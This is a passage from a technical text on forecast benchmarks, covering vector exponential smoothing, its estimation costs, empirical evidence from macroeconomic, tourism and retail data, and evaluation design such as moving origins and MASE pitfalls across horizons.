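As before, the forecast at every horizon is the latest level. If a₁₂ and a₂₁ are zero, the method reduces to two separate univariate smoothing rules. In *Forecasting Applications of an Adaptive Multiple Exponential Smoothing Model* (1982), Enns and three colleagues developed an early version for automated industrial forecasting and allowed the smoothing matrix to change from period to period.

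Poloni and Sbrana (2014), in *A note on forecasting demand using the multivariate exponential smoothing framework*, write the rule for all N series at once as

ŷ(t) = (I − Θ) y(t−1) + Θ ŷ(t−1)

where ŷ(t) is the forecast of y(t), and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix Θ (theta) contains the weights on the old forecasts, so the smoothing matrix is A = I − Θ.

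The best Θ follows from a local-level model for several series, in which both the level changes η and the noise ε may be correlated across series. Call their covariance matrices Σ(η) and Σ(ε). The change in the series from one period to the next is η(t) + ε(t) − ε(t−1). It has a covariance matrix of Σ(η) + 2Σ(ε), and its covariance with the previous change is −Σ(ε). Poloni and Sbrana look for the Θ that reproduces both, which leads to a quadratic equation with the solution

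Θ = ½ [Q + 2I − (Q² + 4Q)^½], where Q = Σ(η) Σ(ε)⁻¹

Here Q is the matrix version of the signal-to-noise ratio q, and the power of ½ is a matrix square root. Subtracting Θ from I gives

A = ½ [(Q² + 4Q)^½ − Q]

which has the same form as the formula for α in univariate smoothing. The covariance matrix of the one-step forecast errors is Θ⁻¹ Σ(ε), and the MSEs of the individual series are on its diagonal. Covariances therefore affect the point forecasts in vector smoothing, as they don't in a random walk.

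### A worked example with two series

Suppose two series have independent noise with a variance of 1, so Σ(ε) = I. The changes in their levels each have a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is 0.2, so their correlation is 0.8. The series could be the sales of two shops in the same town, where local incomes move both levels and random events affect each shop separately.

Because the two series are alike, one can find the smoothing matrix without a matrix square root by smoothing their sum and their difference. The level of the sum has changes with a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and its noise has a variance of 2, so q is 0.45. For the difference, the corresponding variances are 0.1 and 2, so q is 0.05. The univariate formula gives an α of 0.48 for the sum and 0.20 for the difference. Converting back to the separate series,

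own share = (0.48 + 0.20)/2 = 0.34

cross share = (0.48 − 0.20)/2 = 0.14

Each level thus moves by 34% of its own forecast error and 14% of the other's. If both series come in one unit above their forecasts, both levels rise by 0.48. The level changes are correlated and the noise is not, so a joint jump is probably a change in level. If one series is a unit above and the other a unit below, each level moves by only 0.20, because opposite errors are more likely to be noise. Univariate smoothing moves each level by 0.39 in both cases.

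| One-step MSE, except in the last row | No change | Univariate smoothing | Vector smoothing | Vector gain over univariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each series | 2.25 | 1.64 | 1.59 | 3.0% |
| Sum of the two | 4.90 | 3.92 | 3.87 | 1.3% |
| Difference between the two | 4.10 | 2.64 | 2.50 | 5.5% |
| Each series, 12 steps ahead | 5.00 | 4.39 | 4.34 | 1.1% |

*Results with the true coefficients, before any estimation error.*

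Univariate smoothing lowers the MSE by 27% compared with the no-change forecast, and vector smoothing lowers it by another 3%. More than 90% of the total improvement therefore comes from averaging out each series' own noise. Both gains shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens.

The gain is largest for the difference, but it doesn't require a vector model. Smoothing the difference as a single series with its own α of 0.20 also gives an MSE of 2.50. This works because the two series have the same variances. Poloni and Sbrana point out that smoothing an aggregate directly loses some information in less symmetric systems.

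The shares can also be unequal. If the second series' noise has a variance of 4 instead of 1, its level should move by 21% of the first series' error and 17% of its own, because the first series is so much less noisy that its error gives more information about the second level. Vector smoothing then lowers the MSE of the noisier series by 3.6% and that of the less noisy one by 1.3%.

### When vector smoothing reduces to univariate smoothing

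Correlation between series isn't enough to make vector smoothing worthwhile. Suppose the covariance matrix of the level changes is q times that of the noise. Then Q = qI, and the formula gives

A = αI, where α is the best univariate smoothing parameter for that q

In the multivariate exponential smoothing model of Enns and colleagues, each series' forecast gives no weight to the other series, and every series has the same smoothing parameter α. Andrew Harvey reported in *Analysis and Generalisation of a Multivariate Exponential Smoothing Model* (1986) that this structure lets forecasters use univariate methods to estimate the model and forecast with it. He extended the result to models with trends and seasonal effects.

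Fernandez-Macho and Harvey (1990), in *Seemingly Unrelated Time Series Equations and a Test for Homogeneity*, call such a system homogeneous because any weighted sum of the series follows the same type of process, with the same signal-to-noise ratio. A jump shared by several series is then no more likely to be a change in level than a jump in one series alone, so the other series' errors don't help to forecast any one series. The paper also provides a test for homogeneity, which a forecaster could run before deciding whether to estimate a full smoothing matrix.

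The next table shows the two-series example with different correlations. Each series always has noise with a variance of 1 and level changes with a variance of 0.25.

| Correlation of level changes | Correlation of noise | Own share | Cross share | Vector gain in one-step MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1.0% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 8.6% |
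| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.48 | −0.17 | 2.8% |

The gain depends on the difference between the two correlations. When both are 0.8, vector smoothing is no better than univariate smoothing, even though the series move closely together. The cross share is negative in the last row. For example, if bad weather keeps customers away from two otherwise unrelated shops, a joint fall in sales is probably temporary, and the forecaster should react less to it than to a fall at one shop.

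Triantafyllopoulos cites a 1992 objection by Barbosa and Harrison that homogeneous models are restrictive because one can split them into separate univariate models. This restriction is convenient for a benchmark because it provides a joint forecast distribution with correlated errors and requires little more computation than univariate smoothing.

### The cost of a full smoothing matrix

Univariate smoothing has one α per series, or N in total, while vector smoothing with a full smoothing matrix has N² coefficients, or N − 1 more per equation. By the earlier approximation for estimation error, using information from the other series is worthwhile only if it lowers the MSE by more than about (N − 1)/T, where T is the number of observations.

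The next table extends the example to more series. Every pair has a correlation of 0.8 between level changes and independent noise.

| Series | Univariate coefficients | Smoothing-matrix coefficients | Distinct entries in error covariance | Gain before estimation error | Observations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.0% | 31 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 | 6.4% | 57 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 8.3% | 98 |
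| 20 | 20 | 400 | 210 | 9.7% | 176 |

Adding series gives more information about the common movements, but the gain levels off while the number of coefficients keeps growing. With ten series and 80 quarters of data, vector smoothing would do slightly worse than univariate smoothing, even though the series are closely related and the model is correct. A forecaster who knew that the ten series were alike could use one own share and one cross share for all of them, and so avoid most of the accuracy lost by estimating so many coefficients.

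Riise and Tjozstheim (1984), in *Theory and practice of multivariate arma forecasting*, compare multivariate and univariate forecasts for a broader class of models. In theory, the multivariate model does at least as well as the univariate one, but it may not do better. Peña and Sánchez (2007), in *Measuring the Advantages of Multivariate vs. Univariate Forecasts*, offer a way to estimate the possible gain before building the multivariate model.

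### Estimation difficulties

For a long time, the difficulty of computing estimates discouraged forecasters from using vector smoothing. The standard method, maximum likelihood, searches for the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. The search can fail to converge, and the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of series.

Poloni and Sbrana replace the large search with many small ones. They fit a univariate smoothing model to each series and to the sum of each pair, which makes N(N+1)/2 models. Each model gives the variance of the changes and their covariance with the previous changes. They get the covariance between two series from the variance of their sum, which equals the two variances plus twice the covariance. They then put the resulting matrices into the formula for Θ.

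In simulations with three series and 200 observations, this took about 3 seconds, compared with more than 200 for maximum likelihood. The estimates of Θ were also more accurate in every case. Pelagatti and Sbrana, in *Estimating large-scale multivariate local level models with application to stochastic volatility*, developed another fast method, which estimated a system of 20 series in 10 seconds instead of 25 minutes. It estimated a system of 100 series in a few minutes, while exact maximum likelihood produced no result. The method was somewhat less accurate, especially in small systems. With three series, its average error in the covariances of the level changes was 0.031, compared with 0.006 for maximum likelihood.

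Faster computation doesn't make the data more informative. In one of Poloni and Sbrana's two-series simulations, the noise was much larger than the level changes. With 200 observations, the average error in Θ was 7% of its size, or about 0.04 per coefficient. The true cross shares in that simulation were −0.04 and −0.02, so even 200 observations were too few to distinguish them from zero.

In the two-series simulations, the errors hardly affected the one-step forecasts, which were almost equally accurate with Poloni and Sbrana's estimates, the maximum-likelihood estimates and the true coefficients. Poloni and Sbrana did not include univariate smoothing in this comparison, but their formula implies that vector smoothing, even with the true coefficients, lowers the one-step MSE by less than 1% relative to univariate smoothing in both systems. The simulations are therefore good evidence that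 the fast method works, but not that vector smoothing is worth using.

Trends add further coefficients. *Forecasting Australian Macroeconomic variables, evaluating innovations state space approaches* (de Silva, 2010) describes vector versions of Holt's method and the damped trend, with separate matrices for the level, the slope and the damping. These matrices can't all be estimated freely from the data, so either the damping matrix or the slope matrix must be diagonal. In de Silva's eight-variable system, the level matrix alone has 64 coefficients, and the first forecasts use 80 quarters of data. The estimates must also satisfy invertibility, a condition that ensures the influence of old observations dies out.

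To simplify estimation, de Silva assumes that the forecast errors of different series are uncorrelated within a period. This may do little harm to the point forecasts, but it reintroduces the spread problem at a horizon of one period. A forecaster who uses such a model as a benchmark for joint forecasts should re-estimate the error covariances from the model's past forecast errors.

### Between separate and fully linked

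When all series share one smoothing parameter α, all the data help to estimate it, but each series' level still responds only to its own errors. Harvey's reduction leads to this model. Sharing α reduces estimation error if the best values are similar across series. But if the best values are 0.2 for one series and 0.6 for another, using 0.4 for both raises each one-step MSE by about 6%.

Chen, Boylan and Svetunkov (2023), in *Cross-Learning with Short Seasonal Time Series*, argue that researchers have concentrated on two extremes, in which the series share nothing or everything. Their classification lets the forecaster decide separately whether the series share smoothing parameters, starting values or whole components such as a seasonal pattern. Svetunkov, Chen and Boylan (2023) set it out in full in *A new taxonomy for vector exponential smoothing*. Chen and colleagues cite a 1998 study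 of telecommunications series in which common smoothing parameters gave better forecasts than individually optimized ones, although nobody had optimized the common values. Sharing probably helps more with seasonal patterns, since a monthly pattern needs twelve starting values for every series.

Another compromise is to start with univariate forecasts and correct them using the other series. *Multivariate exponential smoothing* (1989) does this, and its forecasts approach the best possible ones under certain local-level and trend models. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) includes a similar design for neural networks that limits how far the other series can move a fixed univariate forecast.

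### The case for univariate benchmarks

Univariate benchmarks need little computation, are easy to reproduce, and remain usable with short histories or many series. They also make a candidate model's gain easier to interpret, because the gain can come from information in other series that the benchmark does not use. A vector benchmark already uses some of that information.

Recent neural-network research provides some evidence that forecasting each series separately is robust. *Hyperbolic Time Series Forecasting with Learnable Decomposition and Manifold Dynamics* (2026) compares two versions of the same network, one that processes each series separately and one that processes them jointly. On air-quality data from Shunyi, the separate version's MSE was lower at three of four horizons, by 9% at the shortest, but 4% higher at the longest. On solar-power data with 137 series, the MSE of one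 joint version roughly tripled beyond 96 steps. These networks are far more complex than exponential smoothing, so the results support only the general point that linking many series can make forecasts less stable.

Beating a univariate benchmark doesn't prove that links between series are useful, because a VAR differs from univariate smoothing in its lags and its treatment of trends as well as its use of other series. A cleaner test compares the candidate with its own univariate version, as when a VAR was compared with an AR(1) on the artificial markets. *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) makes this comparison for Chronos-2, a pretrained neural network that can forecast series separately or together. Joint forecasting lowered the average RMSE by 21% for share prices and 78% for interest rates. The second figure is surprisingly large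 for series that are usually close to random walks. It could reflect unusually poor separate forecasts as well as good joint ones, so the joint forecasts also need to be compared with the no-change forecast.

The result also depends on the method. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* finds that neural networks that forecast well give different results about which other series are useful. Even a series closely related to the target may add nothing if the target's own history already contains the same information.

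### The case for multivariate benchmarks

The strongest reason to use a multivariate benchmark is that someone will use the forecasts jointly, as a portfolio manager or the refiner in the spread example would. West argues that the decision a forecast is meant to inform should guide the choice of model. In his mutual-fund example, the models that produced the highest portfolio returns linked the funds differently from the models that fitted the data best.

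A vector benchmark also shows whether a complex model does better than a simple way of sharing information between series. Suppose a VAR has an MSE of 1.62 on the two series in the worked example. It beats the no-change forecast by 28% and univariate smoothing by 1%, but vector smoothing does better, at 1.59. The VAR benefits from information in the other series, but its many lags are a less efficient way to use it.

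That argument holds only if the vector benchmark is well estimated. With 20 series and a short history, vector smoothing may be worse than univariate smoothing, which would make it easier to beat. Comparing against both versions is therefore safer than replacing the univariate one with the multivariate one.

### A sequence of benchmarks

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by starting with the simplest benchmark and adding one feature at a time. Each comparison should use the same series, forecast origins and horizon.

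| Comparison | What a lower MSE suggests |
|---|---|
| Univariate smoothing against no change | The latest values contain temporary noise |
| Smoothing with one shared α against separate α's | The series are similar enough for pooling to reduce estimation error |
| Vector smoothing against univariate smoothing | One series' forecast errors contain information about another's level |
| Candidate against its own univariate version | Links between the series improve forecasts from this type of model |
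| Candidate against vector smoothing | The candidate captures something beyond noisy, related levels, such as delayed effects |

For series without noise, such as end-of-month exchange rates, the sequence is shorter because all the smoothing benchmarks come close to the no-change forecast. Most of the information about links between the series then comes from comparing the candidate with its univariate version. If the series grow, every smoothing benchmark should treat the trend in the same way. Otherwise, a gain from vector smoothing might come from adding a trend.

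When joint forecasts matter, each benchmark should have an error covariance matrix estimated from its own past forecast errors at the relevant horizon. The forecaster can then repeat the sequence with a score for the joint distribution. The natural starting point is a random walk with estimated covariances. Using independent random walks instead would turn the first step into a test of whether the series are correlated.

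A candidate model may beat its own univariate version but lose to univariate smoothing. In that case, the links between series are useful but the rest of the model is poor. The forecaster could then keep the links and look for a better way to estimate the levels, for example by using the other series to correct univariate smoothing forecasts.

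## What multivariate smoothing has added in practice

In the worked examples of the previous section, vector smoothing with the true coefficients lowered the MSE by up to 10% compared with univariate smoothing. Few researchers have checked how much of that gain remains on real data, where the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients. The clearest gains come from related series that share a seasonal pattern, especially when each series has only a short history. There is much less evidence that one series' forecast errors help predict another series.

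### Australian macroeconomic data

De Silva's study of Australia compares vector smoothing, univariate smoothing and the no-change forecast on the same data. It uses eight quarterly series from 1986 to 2009. The four forecast targets are GDP per person, inflation, the 90-day interest rate and an unemployment rate based on hours worked. The other four series, which provide information about the rest of the world, are American GDP per person, the American Treasury bill rate, the price of Australia's exports relative to its imports, and a trade-weighted exchange rate.

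De Silva first estimated each model on data up to the end of 2005 and forecast the next eight quarters, then moved the forecast origin forward one quarter at a time. This gave 16 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for each series but only nine eight-quarter-ahead forecasts. De Silva used an information criterion to choose the version of univariate smoothing and the version of vector smoothing. De Silva also tested a vector damped trend and a new vector model with an autoregressive part.

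The new model combines smoothing with something like a small VAR. It forecasts each series as a smoothed level plus a temporary component, which depends on the last two values of every series' temporary component and fades as the horizon lengthens. With eight series, the model has 200 coefficients besides its starting values, or 25 per series, as many as a VAR with three lags.

The table shows each method's average rank. For each forecast, the most accurate of the five methods gets a 1 and the least accurate a 5, so a method no better or worse than the others would average 3.

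| Quarters ahead | No change | Univariate smoothing | Vector smoothing | Vector damped trend | Vector model with autoregressive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.02 | 3.69 | 3.10 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 2.70 | 3.02 | 3.55 | 2.89 |
| 3–4 | 2.93 | 2.78 | 2.84 | 3.67 | 2.78 |
| 5–6 | 3.22 | 2.87 | 2.97 | 3.60 | 2.35 |
| 7–8 | 2.95 | 2.84 | 3.14 | 3.68 | 2.39 |

The no-change forecast had the best average rank at one quarter. Vector smoothing ranked behind univariate smoothing at every horizon, which is not surprising with eight series and only 80 quarters of data. By the earlier rule of thumb, a full smoothing matrix has to lower the MSE by about 7/80, or 9%, to offset the error from estimating its extra parameters.

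The vector damped trend had the worst average rank throughout, yet at seven to eight quarters it made the most accurate forecast 32% of the time, compared with 10% for univariate smoothing. Its forecasts were therefore either very good or very bad. Univariate smoothing was seldom the best method but ranked better than average at every horizon, which is useful in a benchmark.

From five quarters on, the model with the autoregressive part ranked clearly ahead of the others. This is the study's best evidence for a multivariate model, but the way the number of lags was chosen weakens it. De Silva tried versions with one, two and three lags and kept the two-lag version after it had done best on these same forecasts, which a forecaster in 2005 could not have known when choosing a version. In that initial comparison, the one-lag version ranked slightly behind the no-change forecast at five to six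 quarters (2.78 against 2.72).

The sample is also small, so the new model's lead of 0.52 in average rank over univariate smoothing at five to six quarters could be due to chance. The comparison uses 92 forecasts across the four series, but they overlap heavily and are all for quarters between 2007 and 2009. If the forecasts were independent and the methods equally good, the difference between two average ranks would have a standard error of √(5/92), or 0.23, and the lead would be significant. If they contain only as much information as a dozen independent forecasts, the standard error is about 0.65, which is larger than the lead. The global financial crisis dominates this period, so the ranking could mostly reflect how each model happened to handle the crisis.

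Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from links between series, because letting a temporary component fade can also improve long-horizon forecasts of a single series. The closest univariate comparison is with an ARIMA model, which can also separate lasting from temporary changes. In a second ranking of five methods, the ARIMA model did better at one quarter (2.56 against 3.13) and the new vector model at five to six quarters (2.52 against 3.12). This suggests that the links may help at longer horizons, but the two models differ in other ways. A version of the new model without links would have been a cleaner comparison.

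The no-change forecast was also at a disadvantage for GDP per person, which usually grows, because de Silva's benchmark has no drift. Univariate smoothing was clearly more accurate than no change for this series but less accurate for interest rates. For inflation and unemployment the two were almost identical, probably because the estimated smoothing parameter was close to 1. The study tests only point forecasts, since the vector models treat the errors of different series as uncorrelated.

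### Tests on American data, tourism and simulated series

De Silva had already developed this type of vector model with Rob Hyndman and Ralph Snyder. In *The vector innovations structural time series framework* (2010), they illustrated it with the exchange rates of the British pound and US dollar against the Australian dollar, then compared its accuracy with that of common univariate and multivariate methods on series from a large macroeconomic database. De Silva later summarized the results by saying that the vector models forecast American data accurately compared with alternatives such as the VAR. Beating a VAR is a weaker result than beating univariate smoothing, because an unrestricted VAR loses so much accuracy to estimation error.

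*Multivariate exponential smoothing for forecasting tourist arrivals* (2012) provides more direct support. Athanasopoulos and de Silva forecast arrivals in Australia and New Zealand from 11 source countries, using vector versions of simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend, each with a changing seasonal pattern added. These models were generally more accurate than the univariate alternatives. Tourist arrivals are a promising case for vector smoothing because holidays and events in the destination country affect visitors from many places at once. However, the result doesn't separate the benefit of estimating the seasonal pattern jointly from the benefit of linking the levels, and de Silva helped develop the models in all three of these studies.

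An older paper, *Multivariate exponential smoothing*, also reports encouraging results for a multivariate method, which corrects univariate forecasts using the other series. It compares the method with univariate and multivariate alternatives on two real pairs of series, too few to show how often the correction would help.

Simulations by Poloni and Sbrana indicate roughly how much data is needed to estimate the links between series. In one of their two-series systems, the noise and the level changes are of similar size. Their formula gives true cross shares of −0.07 and −0.03, so each level should move slightly against the other series' error. Using these shares lowers the one-step MSE by 0.6% for one series and 0.1% for the other, compared with univariate smoothing. With 200 observations, the typical error in each estimated coefficient is about 0.06, as large as the cross shares. Estimating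 one more coefficient per equation raises the MSE by roughly 0.5%, which cancels almost all of the 0.6% gain.

With 1,000 observations, the typical error falls to about 0.02, and vector smoothing should forecast the first series slightly better. Collecting that many quarterly observations would take 250 years, so links this weak are only worth estimating for series recorded daily or hourly.

### Products with a shared seasonal pattern

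Vector methods can also improve forecasts by estimating something that several series have in common. Svetunkov and colleagues designed their vector smoothing method to do this, and Chen and colleagues tested it on the Walmart sales data from the M5 competition. They summed the daily sales into monthly totals for seven departments in each of ten stores, giving 70 series of 63 months. They then grouped the series by department and by whether they were seasonal, and dropped one series that was alone in its group.

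Chen and colleagues tested the models on the last 12 months. They estimated the models once on the 51 months before that and once on only the last 24 of those 51. The table shows the median ratio of each method's mean absolute error to that of the no-change forecast.

| Months of data | Type of series | Univariate smoothing | Vector smoothing | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Seasonal (57) | 0.924 | 0.888 | −3.9% |
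| 51 | Non-seasonal (12) | 1.015 | 1.029 | +1.4% |
| 24 | Seasonal (57) | 1.003 | 0.974 | −2.9% |
| 24 | Non-seasonal (12) | 0.997 | 0.974 | −2.3% |

With two years of data, univariate smoothing did no better than the no-change forecast on the seasonal series, because two observations of each month are too few to estimate a seasonal pattern well. Forecasting ten stores separately would require estimating 120 starting values for their monthly patterns from 240 observations. If the stores share a starting pattern, there are only 12 values to estimate, each from 20 observations instead of two. Events that affect every store in the same month make those 20 observations less informative than 20 independent ones.

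The software could choose what the stores in each group shared. In six of the seven seasonal groups, it chose common smoothing parameters and a common starting seasonal pattern, which then developed separately for each store. In the seventh, the stores also shared the same seasonal pattern throughout. None of the selected models had a common level. The gains therefore came almost entirely from sharing estimates rather than from using one store's latest forecast error to predict another store's sales.

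A 2004 study of 56 products in three families, cited by Chen and colleagues, similarly found that common seasonal smoothing parameters gave better forecasts than smoothing each product separately. But sharing too much can do harm. In simulations by Svetunkov and colleagues, the most restrictive models did badly when the series differed, mainly because they forced the seasonal patterns to stay the same.

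The Walmart test uses only one forecast origin, so an unusual year could have affected all the stores. Only the vector models used logarithms of sales, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues also expected sharing to help more with short histories, but for the seasonal series the gain was larger with 51 months than with 24. A benefit of 3% to 4% is plausible, but this test can't establish its exact size.

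The results for forecast intervals are mixed. With 24 months of data, the univariate method's 95% intervals contained the outcome only 89% of the time, compared with 97% for vector smoothing. But the vector intervals were about six times as wide, which would make them nearly useless for deciding how much stock to hold. With 51 months, the vector intervals were 2% narrower than the univariate ones, and their coverage was slightly closer to 95%.

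### Joint forecasting across many datasets

All of these studies are small. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) test much more broadly whether forecasting series together helps, although with pretrained neural networks instead of vector smoothing. Their benchmark, *fev-bench*, has 100 forecasting tasks, 35 of which involve several target series. They ran two networks, Chronos-2 and Toto-1.0, on these 35 tasks, once with the series together and once with each series separately.

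They measure accuracy with a skill score, which is 1 minus the average ratio of a model's loss to that of the seasonal no-change forecast. Joint forecasting raised the score from 54.4% to 55.0% for Chronos-2 and from 54.1% to 54.7% for Toto-1.0, which means it reduced the loss by about 1.3% in both cases. These gains are far smaller than those in the previous section for Chronos-2 on share prices and interest rates, so those results are probably exceptional.

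The average may not apply to economic data. Of the 35 tasks, 17 involve monitoring data from computer systems and only five are macroeconomic. The loss also scores each series separately, so it does not reward predicting how the series' errors move together. Chronos-2 ran with cross-learning, a setting that shares information between series. If that setting stayed on when Chronos-2 forecast each series separately, the comparison understates the value of joint forecasting. Toto-1.0 had no such setting and showed the same gain, so any distortion is probably small.

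The same benchmark shows that a multivariate network can beat univariate smoothing by a wide margin mainly because it forecasts single series better, with little help from links between series. For point forecasts on all 100 tasks, automatically selected exponential smoothing had an average error 16% lower than that of the no-change forecast. Compared with smoothing, the error was 28% lower for TiRex, a pretrained network that forecasts each series separately, and 34% lower for Chronos-2, which can also use the other series and outside information.

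Most of the tasks use hourly, daily or weekly data with strong repeating patterns, and the smoothing methods could use only the last 1,000 observations. The 28% and 34% figures are not a good guide to what a network would gain on quarterly inflation.

### Explanatory variables

Another way to use multivariate information is to add explanatory variables, or covariates, which are used to make the forecast but are not forecast themselves. The evidence on them seems contradictory. In *The tourism forecasting competition* (2011), pure time-series methods, which use only the past of the series being forecast, were more accurate than models with explanatory variables. On fev-bench, by contrast, covariates improved the forecasts far more than joint forecasting did.

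The difference probably comes from what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. Models of tourism demand typically use incomes, prices and exchange rates. To predict next year's arrivals from next year's incomes, a forecaster must first predict the incomes, and any errors carry over to the arrivals forecast. Many of the covariates in fev-bench, such as public holidays and planned promotions, are known in advance.

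Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *$t_0$* with t0-alpha, a network they developed to use covariates. They ran it with and without covariates on the same fev-bench tasks, and separated tasks where some covariates are known in advance from those where only past values are available. The next table gives their skill scores and those of Shchur and colleagues as reductions in loss.

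| Information added | Network | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other target series | Chronos-2 | 35 | 54.4% | 55.0% | 1.3% |
| Other target series | Toto-1.0 | 35 | 54.1% | 54.7% | 1.3% |
| Covariates, past values only | t0-alpha | 12 | 32.9% | 35.6% | 4% |
| Covariates, some known in advance | t0-alpha | 30 | 36.7% | 43.0% | 10% |
| All covariates | Chronos-2 | 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | 10% |
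| Covariates known in advance | TabPFN-TS | 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | 13% |

A VAR or vector smoothing model normally uses only past values, so the first three rows are the relevant ones for judging it. The larger gains in the last three rows depend on information about the future.

The effect of covariates also varied widely between tasks. For German electricity prices, giving t0-alpha the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind power reduced the loss by 51%. For daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain, adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days reduced it by 43%. On the M5 data, adding prices and calendar events changed the loss by less than 2% for weekly and monthly sales. In 11 of the 30 tasks with covariates known in advance, using them made the forecasts worse, by as much as 15% for an electricity series with weather data.

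Some of the benefit on fev-bench is also unrealistic. Several energy and air-quality tasks treat recorded weather as known in advance, whereas a real forecaster would have only a weather forecast. The German electricity result is more convincing in this respect, because the operator's forecasts are available the day before.

### When other series are worth using

The previous section showed that a correlated series is useful only if it also contains news that the target's past values do not yet reflect, as WTI prices did for the refiners' cost of oil. Two daily exchange rates may be just as closely correlated, but traders learn the news about both at the same time.

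Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested 14 multivariate methods on 25 datasets in *TFB* and found that modelling links between series can make forecasts substantially more accurate, particularly where the series are strongly correlated. This is compatible with the small average gain on fev-bench if most datasets have weak links or links that each series' own history already reflects.

In one of their comparisons, on NASDAQ stock market data, a VAR had an error of 0.462, compared with 0.522 for the best of four neural and linear networks designed for long-range forecasting. The worst was Crossformer, at 0.745, even though it was designed to use links between series. How a model is estimated evidently matters at least as much as whether it includes links. The comparison did not include a no-change forecast, so the VAR may have been more accurate only because its forecasts stayed closer to a random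 walk.

For a few macroeconomic series with 20 or 30 years of quarterly data, univariate smoothing is still the safer benchmark. For a family of products or regions with short seasonal histories, a vector benchmark with shared parameters and a shared starting seasonal pattern is harder to beat. If a candidate model beats only univariate smoothing on such data, its entire gain may come from a better estimate of the common seasonal pattern.

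## Running, scoring and testing the comparison at each horizon

Some of the results in the previous section were hard to interpret because of how researchers ran the comparisons. De Silva chose two lags after seeing which version forecast best, and the Walmart test used a single forecast origin. A forecaster can avoid both problems by choosing the design before seeing any results and by repeating the forecasts from many origins. It is harder to decide how to score the forecasts and how to tell a real difference from luck, especially at long horizons.

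### Fixing the design in advance

The forecaster first writes down the horizons, the benchmarks and an exact definition of the target. "Inflation twelve months ahead", for example, could mean the price rise over the whole year or the rise in the twelfth month alone, and a model may do well on one and badly on the other. For a commodity price, the definition should state whether the target is a monthly average or a month-end value, since that affects which no-change forecast is suitable.

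The choice of benchmark should depend only on data from before the first forecast origin. *4Cast Lab* (Gogas, 2026) describes a free forecasting program that automatically compares the random walk with the historical mean on the fitting data and keeps the more accurate one as the benchmark for the test period.

### Moving the forecast origin

At each forecast origin, the forecaster estimates the candidate and the benchmark on the data available by then, forecasts every horizon with both, and then moves the origin forward one period. Choices such as the number of lags or the tightness of a prior should also be made again at each origin, because a setting chosen on the full sample uses outcomes that the forecasts are supposed to predict.

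Longer horizons leave fewer forecasts to score. With 100 quarters of data and a first origin at quarter 60, there are 40 forecasts one quarter ahead but only 33 eight quarters ahead. If a recession falls among the seven outcomes or origins missing at the longer horizon, the scores at the two horizons aren't comparable, so it is worth repeating the calculation with the same origins for every horizon.

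The forecaster also has to choose between an expanding window, which keeps all past data, and a rolling window, which drops an old observation whenever it adds a new one. Expanding windows give less noisy coefficients, while rolling windows adapt faster when the economy changes. The choice can change which model has the lower MSE, as in an example from *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* that uses American GDP growth from 1985 to 2004. The benchmark is an autoregression with one lag, and the candidate adds four lags of an index of economic activity. With a rolling window, the candidate's MSE is 3.93 and the benchmark's is 3.89, a ratio of 1.01. With an expanding window, the figures are 3.67 and 3.80, a ratio of 0.97.

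### Data as first published

Statistical agencies revise GDP, employment and many other figures for years. If an agency first reports last quarter's growth as 2.0% and later revises it to 2.6%, the no-change forecast to score is 2.0%, because that was the figure available at the time. A fair test uses archived data releases to reconstruct what a forecaster had at each origin, as Baumeister and Kilian did for the oil price. Giving revised data to both the model and the benchmark doesn't make the test fair, because a model with many series may gain more from the revisions than a forecast that uses a single number.

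The forecaster must also decide which data release to treat as the outcome. The first release is closest to what people were trying to predict at the time, while a later one is usually closer to the truth. Either is reasonable if both forecasts are scored against the same release. Exchange rates and share prices don't have this problem because they aren't revised.

### One ratio per horizon

For a single series, the clearest score is a separate error ratio for each horizon, because pooling the horizons hides differences in accuracy between them. If the series is a random walk, the MSE of the no-change forecast is twelve times as large at twelve months as at one. In a sum of MSEs over horizons of one to twelve months, the one-month forecasts would make up about 1% of the total and the twelve-month forecasts about 15%.

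The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is riskier at long horizons because it divides the errors at every horizon by the same one-step error from the fitting data. For a random walk, the typical absolute error of the no-change forecast grows with the square root of the horizon h, so its MASE does too.

| Months ahead | MASE of the no-change forecast | MASE of a candidate that is 10% more accurate |
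|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 2.20 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 3.12 |
| 24 | 4.90 | 4.41 |

*Expected values for a random walk with normally distributed changes.*

This candidate is 10% better than the no-change forecast at every horizon, but a reader who took 1 as the dividing line would conclude that it beats that forecast only at one month.

The dividing line can also shift for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods for forecasting monthly spending by 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace for technical services. They scaled each method's errors by those of the seasonal no-change forecast (MASE) and wrote that a score below 1 beats that forecast. But the seasonal no-change forecast had an average MASE of 1.235. Eleven methods scored between 1 and 1.235,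 so they appeared to be worse than the seasonal no-change forecast even though their average scaled error was lower.

Dividing the candidate's MASE by the benchmark's MASE for the same series and horizon cancels the denominators and leaves a ratio of absolute errors. In an example from 4Cast Lab, the candidate has a MASE of 1.287 and the random walk has 1.051, so the ratio is 1.22.

### Summarizing several series

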